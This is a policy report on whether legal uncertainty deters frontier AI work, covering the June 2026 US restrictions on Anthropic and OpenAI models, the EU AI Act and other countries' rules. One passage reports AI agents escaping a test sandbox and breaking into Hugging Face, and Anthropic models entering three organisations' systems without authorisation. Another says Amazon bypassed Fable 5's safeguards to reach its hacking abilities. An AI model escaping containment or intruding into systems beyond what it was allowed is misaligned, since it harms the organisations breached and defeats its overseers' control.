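In May, the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order on reviewing advanced models, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other partners, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation was voluntary, and federal agencies had 60 days to design the process.

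The agencies were still working on it when the government began restricting models:

- **9 June:** Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, but with safeguards to keep people from its strongest hacking abilities.
- **12 June:** At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. It disabled them for every customer, as it announced in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
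- **25 June:** News broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.
- **26 June:** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. The administration also announced that it would partly lift the ban on Mythos 5, but it left Fable 5 blocked without explaining why.
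- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and access returned the next day.
- **7–9 July:** The government cleared GPT-5.6, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, as Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported.

### Why a limit on foreigners affected everyone

The directive did not forbid Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking access from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

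Many people also use Claude without an Anthropic account, through other companies' products, such as sales software and coding tools, which send requests to Anthropic automatically. If a Canadian engineer at an American bank typed a question into one of these tools, Anthropic might see only that the bank had sent it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that such indirect use can count as a "deemed export", the legal term for giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed all its business customers to check their users' nationalities.

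Developers had little reason to build such checks beforehand. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have been able to separate its users and keep part of the business, so some of the damage came from the order's suddenness rather than from what it prohibited.

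### Security reasons and unexplained decisions

The government was worried about hacking. It acted after Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and access its cybersecurity abilities, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic had argued that the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought the company had given the government its case by describing its product as a weapon. The administration believed a staggered release of GPT-5.6 would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments had access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

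Events over the next few weeks supported the general concern by showing that current models could hack real systems, but they did not show that the method Amazon had found was dangerous. OpenAI admitted that AI agents running on its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, as Wu (2026) reported in *热点问答丨白宫为何召集美国人工智能企业开会* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

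Anthropic argued that it was not. It said the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The US government had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear process set out in law. Anthropic had just lost its best product, so it had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government had not given it a detailed written reason.

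Anthropic added new filters, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested them before the models returned. The settlement did not establish who was right, and Paubox reports that Anthropic still maintained that Amazon's method had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026), but another developer could not tell from that word what its own model would have to do.

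The restriction on OpenAI was less severe but also hard to predict. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. But it did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The criteria for approval were unclear. OpenAI said it was holding a limited preview at the government's request, so the restriction was formally voluntary.

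Some observers thought the directive was a punishment, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. The restriction on OpenAI makes it less likely that hostility toward Anthropic was the only motive, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order.

PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico, collects complaints from late June. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wanted a formal process instead of one-off decisions. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". Industry representatives also admitted they were wary of pressing the White House for answers because they feared it might respond with export controls. Such fear can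 prolong uncertainty, since a company that would benefit from a clear answer may think it safer not to ask.

### The review process after June

A White House official announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials presented it to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai that the White House would share the details only with the companies at the meeting (*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

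The framework covered closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, if they had the most advanced abilities and might threaten national security. It left out open-weight models, so a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's parameters. Nobody could then recall the model if it proved dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic were unlikely to publish the parameters of their best models, since they earn their money by selling access to them.

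The companies at the meeting learned the procedure, but investors and start-ups that weren't there did not. Much was unsettled even for those who attended. The threshold for review was secret, and participants were still discussing afterwards whether they needed another meeting to settle details. Three senior officials shared responsibility, and nobody was in overall charge. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, expected the companies and the government to keep negotiating what counted as "most advanced", according to Wu.

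Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's CSET, told Gao that this was in effect a system of soft compliance. In her view, a company had no real freedom to refuse once the White House decided that its model was a security risk. The events of June support this. Trump's executive order did not authorise mandatory preclearance, but the government still blocked Fable 5 under its separate export-control powers. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards and replace changing, improvised instructions with transparent rules.

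When Anthropic went public in November, Congress had still not passed the FRONTIER Act or the Senate's September draft. Either would have given officials a legal procedure for blocking a dangerous model. Without one, the government could in principle restrict models suddenly again, as it had in June.

### Releases and sales

Fable 5 became unavailable three days after it went on sale and stayed unavailable for about 18 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public about two weeks after the limited preview, though part of that delay might have happened without the restrictions, since OpenAI had been prepared to stagger the launch. Older models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. Khan's warning in late June of "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" was fairly accurate at the time, but the moratorium ended within two weeks. By late October, Anthropic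 had released Opus 5 and OpenAI had released Astra, both of which Mowshowitz discusses.

Sales kept growing during the shutdown. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $47 billion in late May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). By July it was more than $65 billion, according to an investor newsletter, Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The direct loss can't have been very large. Even if Anthropic had made no sales for 18 days, not even of its older models, it would have lost about $3.2 billion at the July rate, or roughly 2.5% of the $131 billion in cash it later had.

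Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed afterwards, from roughly 140% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter. Together, these figures imply revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

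The timing makes it harder to blame the shutdown. It fell entirely in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled, and both models were back on 1 July, the first day of the third quarter. Customers might still have trusted Anthropic less after June and bought less as a result. Mowshowitz gives other reasons, including a poor reception for several Opus models, strong competition from Astra and a possible summer lull. Customers also disliked Anthropic's practice of keeping their Fable data for 30 days to study attacks on its safeguards, a policy it adopted before the directive.

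AI models were improving so quickly that sales would probably have risen anyway, so the published figures don't show whether the shutdown reduced them. If Anthropic's annualised revenue would otherwise have reached $75 billion in July, for example, the shutdown cost it $10 billion.

### The share offering

Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and on 1 June it confidentially filed draft papers for a public offering, according to Fortune (2026). The directive arrived 11 days later. Kahn suggested that it might deter investors, who would wonder whether Anthropic could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling out its models.

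In November Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, compared with about $1.3 trillion at the middle of the original range. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that the offering raised $81 billion, more than any other in history. About $79 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

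Anthropic's valuation in November was about 54% higher than in May, or a little over 40% higher excluding the new investment. Revenue grew by about the same proportion. Investors valued the company at about 21 times its annualised revenue in May and about 22 times in November, so these figures show no sign that they had begun to value it less because of political risk.

The restrictions could still have had a smaller effect on the IPO price. Over the summer, investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). But they expected this after the June restrictions had begun, so the restrictions don't explain the later fall well. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, had also fallen 13% since early October. Ortutay lists several other worries, including a possible regulatory crackdown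 by the new Congress and two that were not about regulation: an AI bubble and the removal of Nvidia's chief executive.

The offering also came more than four months after the controls ended. By then, investors knew that Anthropic had negotiated its models back onto the market in less than three weeks. The company's shares did not trade on an exchange in June, so there is no daily price to show how investors felt while they did not know how long the ban would last.

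### Computing contracts and new training

If companies are waiting for clearer law, spending on long-term computing contracts should fall first, because these contracts are hard to reverse. In November, Anthropic had leases and other deals that required it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months, according to Ortutay. In October, Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The difference may reflect new contracts or a different way of counting.

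Neither total separates contracts signed before June from later ones, so they are better evidence that Anthropic kept its plans than that it expanded them. The company could pay for the first year out of existing cash, but that cash and the proceeds from the share sale together came to only about a quarter of the $900 billion. The rest has to come from future sales, borrowing or investors. These commitments leave the company more exposed to any later restriction that cuts its revenue.

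New training is much harder to observe. The directive restricted who could use two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic from training others, though the company's foreign staff lost access to tools they might have used in research. The release of Opus 5 and Astra is weak evidence about decisions made after June, because work on both may have begun earlier.

As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep training whatever the state of the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did call in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. If Anthropic trains less in future, it may be hard to tell whether the cause was legal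 uncertainty or its own concern about safety.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned of further restrictions like those in June and of political backlash against its position on AI safety. It also warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The prospectus has about 94 pages of risks, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that possible nationalisation is among them.

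*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster. This concern is about how strict the rules are, so it would remain even if every rule were clear.

None of this is strong evidence of deterrence. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A warning that customers might delay purchases doesn't show that any did. Investors could read these warnings before ordering shares, and Dina reports that they ordered nearly seven times as many as Anthropic was offering.

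### Companies missing from the figures

A better test would compare Anthropic with a similar company that faced no restrictions. OpenAI is the most obvious candidate, but the government restricted its model too. OpenAI may also have gained customers while Fable 5 was unavailable, in which case a gap between the two companies would overstate the harm to the industry. Google and Meta are less similar to Anthropic because they earn most of their money from other businesses, and Chinese developers work under different laws and have fewer advanced chips.

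Anthropic is also one of the companies least likely to be deterred. It had more than $100 billion in cash, products in high demand and enough influence to send senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order (Fortune, 2026). A start-up that received the same letter might not have known whom to contact in government.

The shutdown affected many small companies as customers. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every tool that might call the blocked models, switch it off or redirect it to another model, and then check whether the substitute met their contracts and industry rules. A large bank can give that work to its lawyers and engineers, but a small software company might have had to stop developing its own product to do it. Anthropic's accounts would not show that disruption, or any failure by a new AI developer to raise money in June because investors had become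 nervous.

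## Has the EU AI Act discouraged AI development in Europe?

European companies have had years to prepare for the AI Act, whereas the American restrictions of June 2026 took effect within hours. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the law already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Researchers can therefore look for changes in investment before most of the duties applied. But lawmakers kept changing the text and the deadlines, so a founder who reacted in 2021 was responding to rules that differ from the current ones.

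### What the Act covers

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most other systems. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. A company selling such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and let people oversee it.

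General-purpose models have separate rules, which started to apply in August 2025. Developers must document how their models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

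Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Vestbee's *EU AI Act takes effect, and startups push back* (2025). For a leading developer, 3% of turnover is about 11 days of sales. Such a fine would be far larger than California's, so the European law is much more likely to influence a rich company.

The Act largely exempts research. It does not apply to models developed and used only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A European laboratory can therefore train an experimental model without asking permission.

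The exemption covers less for a company that intends to sell a very large model. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission also expects the company to start working on systemic risk when the main training run begins. These duties add work during development, but it still doesn't need permission to train.

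### Where the law is still unclear

The Act often sets a goal, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the technical details to standards. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, regulators presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, took on the job of writing the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The Commission extended the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to begin.

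In *What happened*, Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the work, the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, exceptionally, the organisations could publish a standard without a final vote if a public consultation went well, and would deal with any comments in the next version. A company could then be following a standard that the committee was already rewriting.

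The organisations adopted one important standard, on quality management, on 12 July 2026. It gained official recognition on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The drafting process is also hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

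Late standards may get too much of the blame. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that companies can show compliance in other ways, but the law cannot work without national authorities to enforce it, and many countries were slow to set these up. A start-up with a question about a high-risk product might therefore have had no standard or official to consult.

Risk classification is another source of doubt. The appliedAI Institute could not classify 40% of the systems it examined. Classification is clearer in radiology, which accounts for about 75% of commercial AI medical devices. *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare* concludes that nearly all radiology devices will count as high-risk, so their makers can be fairly sure that the Act covers them, though they are less sure how its checks will fit with those that medical device law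 already requires.

Frontier developers' main guide to their duties under the Act is a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before those duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. Because Meta objected to both unclear rules and strict ones, its refusal cannot show which mattered more.

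Some of the code's wording still needs explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers only the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It distinguishes four roles and offers a checklist for assigning them. It was published almost three months after the rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). This uncertainty may give a developer's lawyers more work, but it seems unlikely to stop a training run.

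### Did postponing the rules help?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties in its Digital Omnibus package. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the duties would have begun. For eight months, companies had to decide whether to pay to meet a deadline that would probably move, though a political agreement in May made the delay much more likely.

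| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each country | August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |

In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement on the final vote, the member states' governments promised "greater legal certainty", and they had some grounds for doing so. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend partly on when standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan around. The delay also gave companies time to use the quality management standard, which gained official recognition about ten weeks after the original compliance date.

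The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo disagrees, arguing in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the reform "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain" because it left most of the underlying problems alone. For example, only a limited number of organisations can carry out the required assessments, and postponing the deadline does not increase that number. The Good Lobby (2026), a civil society group, makes a similar argument and adds that complicated rules favour companies with large legal departments. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry called the reforms too slow and digital rights groups said they went too far.

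Some doubts about the rules will end only when companies and regulators apply them to real systems. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, argue that lawmakers cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance and that, within reason, they should not try. Vague requirements give developers, auditors and regulators room to work out what a term such as "robustness" should mean in practice, and what they learn can then improve the standards or the law. Sandboxes are one of the main places for this work, so delaying them by a year also delayed what developers, auditors and regulators could learn from them.

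The postponement could increase or reduce investment. A company that is waiting to see how the high-risk rules work now has to wait 16 months longer. But the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers significantly change the design, so other companies have more time to launch systems that qualify for the exemption. Companies may also doubt the new dates, since the EU has already moved them once.

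None of this changed the duties on developers of frontier models. But it could affect their sales, because a bank or hospital that builds a high-risk service on one of their models now has more time before the strictest rules apply.

### Fewer start-ups than in America

The best evidence that the Act deterred anyone comes from a university thesis that used data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023. It used difference-in-differences to compare the number of new AI start-ups in the EU and the United States before and after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The EU number fell significantly relative to the US number. The result held in several further checks, including some that accounted for the GDPR and the rest of the world.

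A relative fall can occur even when Europeans are founding more companies. Suppose the number of new start-ups rose from 1,000 to 1,200 a year in Europe and from 2,000 to 3,000 in America. The method would show a relative decline in Europe because the number grew by 20% there and by 50% in America.

This matters because a boom followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. From early 2023 the number of new companies rose by about 20% in industries highly exposed to generative AI, relative to less exposed ones. OpenAI and most of its leading rivals were American. If American founders were quicker to take advantage of the technology, or found it easier to raise money, the gap with Europe would have widened even without a new law. A comparison that stopped in October 2022 would avoid this problem, but it would have only 18 months of data after the proposal.

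The thesis also found that the GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect on the number of start-ups. That is surprising if the cost of compliance was the main deterrent, because the GDPR was already in force and the AI Act was only a proposal. Uncertainty about a future law may deter founders more than the known cost of an existing one, or AI founders may have cared more about a law aimed at AI. The American boom could also have produced the contrast, since it began years after the GDPR.

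Some of the gap may reflect where founders registered their companies. One venture capital firm said in a 2022 survey that it had moved its first significant investment in a high-risk European AI start-up to the United States because of the risk of such regulation. A database that records only head offices would list that start-up as American, even if its engineers stayed in Europe.

The 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models. Lawmakers added duties for those models later, and the duties took effect only after the period covered by the thesis's data. The thesis therefore cannot show how the rules on frontier models affected anyone. Comparing high-risk start-ups with low-risk ones inside Europe would be a better test of the original proposal, because both groups faced the same economy and investors.

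### Little change in healthcare

Healthcare should be one of the first places to show an effect, since so many medical AI products will count as high-risk. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) looked for changes in the number of approved AI devices, new patent filings and venture funding after the Act was announced. They used six years of data from sources such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent database.

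The researchers found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals or patents. OECD data did show a difference in average funding between EU and non-EU countries, but a simple comparison of averages cannot show that the Act caused it.

The study is evidence against a sudden collapse, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Six years is a short period for detecting a change in figures that vary a lot from year to year. A device approved in 2023 may have entered development before the Act was proposed, and patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing. Companies also knew the high-risk rules were years away, so they could keep selling under the existing medical rules.

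Graham and Nur Akcan's results do not yet contradict the industry's predictions, because those were about what would happen once the rules applied. COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health technology, forecast that the proposed Act would raise compliance costs by 30–40% and that European patients would get AI devices much later than Americans. The rules for AI in medical devices will not apply until August 2028, so the forecast remains untested.

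The two studies can both be right. Medical companies were already used to strict regulation and may have seen the Act as one more set of rules to follow, whereas a founder still choosing an industry or country could avoid it. Neither study measured frontier research.

### What companies said they would do

The best-known survey about the Act, *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022), took place in October and November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating the law. It received answers from 113 start-ups in six countries and 15 venture capital firms. Liebl and Klein's employer, appliedAI, promotes the use of AI in industry, and several national AI associations helped run the survey. These groups wanted the law changed, and the published results came with recommendations for changing it.

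When asked how the Act's obligations would affect their business and what they planned to do about them, about half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow their AI development, and about 16% expected it to help their business. The share considering leaving the EU or giving up AI is 16% in the report's summary but around 12% in its body. The summary may divide the number of these answers by the 113 companies, and the body by the 142 responses, since companies could choose more than one option. Both figures represent fewer than 20 start-ups.

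The order of the questions could have encouraged pessimistic answers. Before the start-ups predicted the Act's impact, they read that high-risk AI faced "comprehensive obligations" and were asked how hard each requirement would be to meet. Yet only about a third of the companies thought their main product would be high-risk. A third of them had not studied the Act before the survey.

About 11 of the investment firms (73%) expected European start-ups to become less competitive. The investors also answered the question "With the AI Act being on the horizon, do you consider moving investments?" Answering yes doesn't commit a fund to moving, and a fund that wants a lighter law has a reason to say yes. Around 40% of the firms said they needed to learn more about the Act's risk categories.

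The survey's most useful evidence about ambiguity is its interview with a healthcare start-up. The company, which was developing software to predict dangerous rises in brain pressure, said it could not estimate how much work the Act would require. Selling to hospitals was also difficult, because their lawyers preferred doing nothing to doing something wrong. The founders were seriously considering giving up medical AI to concentrate on music and other creative work. But they also faced costs of €300,000–400,000 under the existing medical device rules, and they had cancelled only one project so far, because of data protection law.

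A later survey asked companies about delays that had already happened, which they can report more reliably than their plans. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes the results, which come from the App Association, a trade group. Nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of small American ones. A third of the European companies had removed or weakened features, mostly because of rules on data handling and safety checks.

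The United States had no comparable federal AI law, but 44% of companies there blamed regulation for delays. Rules specific to Europe can therefore explain at most about 16 percentage points of the European figure. Those points reflect every European rule that might delay a product, including the GDPR. The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply at the time.

According to TechRound's *Experts Comment*, companies in the group's February 2026 survey attributed average annual losses of between €94,000 and €322,000 to legal uncertainty. The sample combined developers in the EU with those in the United Kingdom, where the AI Act is not domestic law. Companies also cannot easily know what they would have earned if the law had been clearer, so these figures are best treated as a measure of frustration.

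### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have left a clearer record when they delayed a product that was already on sale elsewhere. Three of the best-known cases are:

| Product | Reason for the delay | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot (2023) | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy | Google launched it in the EU in July 2023, about two months after most other countries |
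| Apple Intelligence (2024) | Apple said that EU competition rules could force it to weaken privacy and security | Apple brought it to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch |
| Meta's Llama models that can interpret images (2024) | Meta cited the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment | Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 still withheld these models from developers based in the EU |

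These delays were mainly about laws other than the AI Act. Google's delay concerned the GDPR, and Apple's concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies. Meta's dispute at the time was about whether the GDPR allowed it to train models on Europeans' public posts, although its complaint sounds like an objection to the AI Act. Meta had paused that training in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It resumed in 2025, after European data protection authorities published an opinion on how the GDPR applied to AI models.

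Meta's pause is good evidence that unclear law can interrupt training as well as sales. But the training might not have gone ahead even if the rules had been clear from the start, because they could have prohibited it. The pause affected only one source of data, and Meta kept developing its models with other data.

In GovAI's count of model releases, the EU's share of late or missing releases was four percentage points higher than the UK's, a gap of about 15 releases in eight years. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act could explain roughly 15 of these late or missing releases at most. The actual number is probably lower, because the Digital Markets Act doesn't apply in the UK either. The count ended in May 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

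### Mistral

Mistral is the obvious test of whether a company can build frontier models under the Act. Three researchers founded it in Paris in April 2023, two years after the Commission proposed the Act, and raised €105 million within weeks. Mistral raised another €385 million in December 2023, as negotiators agreed on the Act and its duties for general-purpose models. It raised €600 million in June 2024, shortly after the Act's final approval, and €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties took effect. The last round valued the company at €11.7 billion.

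Investors became more willing to fund Mistral as the law became more definite. Mistral had released successful models and investors everywhere were investing heavily in AI, which is a simpler explanation than that they had been waiting for legal clarity. AI's share of European venture capital also grew, reaching 27% in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025).

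The Act may even have helped Mistral a little. European governments and companies wanted a non-American supplier, and the duties on general-purpose models also applied to Mistral's foreign competitors. Investors might have been more cautious about a European developer with large revenues but no political support. Mistral is also only one success, and any founders whom the Act discouraged would not appear in lists of funding rounds.

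Mistral's behaviour does not fit a simple story of deterrence. In July 2025 Mistral and other large European companies, including the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, sent the Commission a letter asking it to pause the Act for two years, arguing that the rules were unclear and overlapped. Mistral also signed the voluntary code that month. The Commission did not pause the duties on general-purpose models, but ASML still invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September.

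## What happens in countries that have not settled their AI law?

The EU postponed parts of a law it had passed. Other governments have promised laws but not passed them, or have passed laws that leave much undecided or require little. If unclear law deters frontier work, developers in these countries should have done less of it than they otherwise would have.

| Country | State of the law | Main remaining doubt | Model development meanwhile |
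|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | No frontier AI law; the bill promised in 2024 has not appeared | Whether a rule will come | Google DeepMind's Gemini |
| **Canada** | AI bill lapsed in January 2025 | Whether a rule will come | Cohere's models for businesses |
| **India** | Guidelines of November 2025 in place of a general AI statute | How officials will use existing powers | Sarvam's state-backed models |
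| **Japan** | 2025 law that promotes AI and carries no fines | How officials will use their power to investigate and advise | Sakana AI's research |
| **South Korea** | Law in force since January 2026; no fines for the first year | What the law means and whether it will last | A national model competition |

Of these developers, only DeepMind is clearly at the frontier. The others are trying to get closer to it or to do well in a narrower field.

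### Britain's promised bill

In July 2024 the British government announced that it would impose legal duties on developers of the most advanced models. In *AI in Business*, a master's thesis at Central European University, Ion (2025) still expected legislation that year. None came, and Britain continues to rely on regulators for fields such as data protection and product safety. In September 2026 a government spokesperson warned against assuming that this would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

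Ministers have since sent conflicting signals. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own models (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, leaving the details to later regulations and a consultation with industry (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026) criticises the amendment in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The amendment could cover a developer because an energy company used the developer's model.

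On 18 November Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, including the lack of any power to halt a model's release (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. He feared that Britain would lose access to the best models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). A developer in London therefore cannot tell whether Britain will regulate frontier models through a dedicated law, a cybersecurity law or neither.

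London-based Google DeepMind kept developing Gemini throughout. By October 2026 the government's AI Security Institute was testing one of the newest versions, Gemini 4 Argon. In September 2025, more than a year after the government promised the bill, Google announced that it would invest £5 billion in Britain over two years. That sum covers data centres as well as DeepMind's research, so it does not show how much went into new models. DeepMind is also unusual because its American parent can pay for research from worldwide sales, and a British law would affect only part of that income.

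### Canada, India and Japan

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems, but it left the definition of that term to later regulations, so developers did not know exactly which systems it would cover. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The government introduced the bill in June 2022, and it lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

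Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, raised $270 million in June 2023 at a valuation of about $2.2 billion and $500 million in July 2024 at $5.5 billion, both while Canada's AI bill was pending. In August 2025, after the bill had lapsed, it raised another $500 million at $6.8 billion. If the bill had been holding investors back, Cohere's valuation should have grown faster after the bill lapsed, but it grew more slowly. Competition and changing enthusiasm for AI could have contributed to the slowdown. The lapse also did not settle the law, since a later government could introduce another bill.

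India came close to licensing AI in March 2024. On 1 March the electronics and IT ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" models to Indian users. The ministry did not explain how a company could tell whether its model was unreliable. Start-ups protested, a minister said the advisory was not meant for them, and on 15 March the ministry withdrew the permission requirement.

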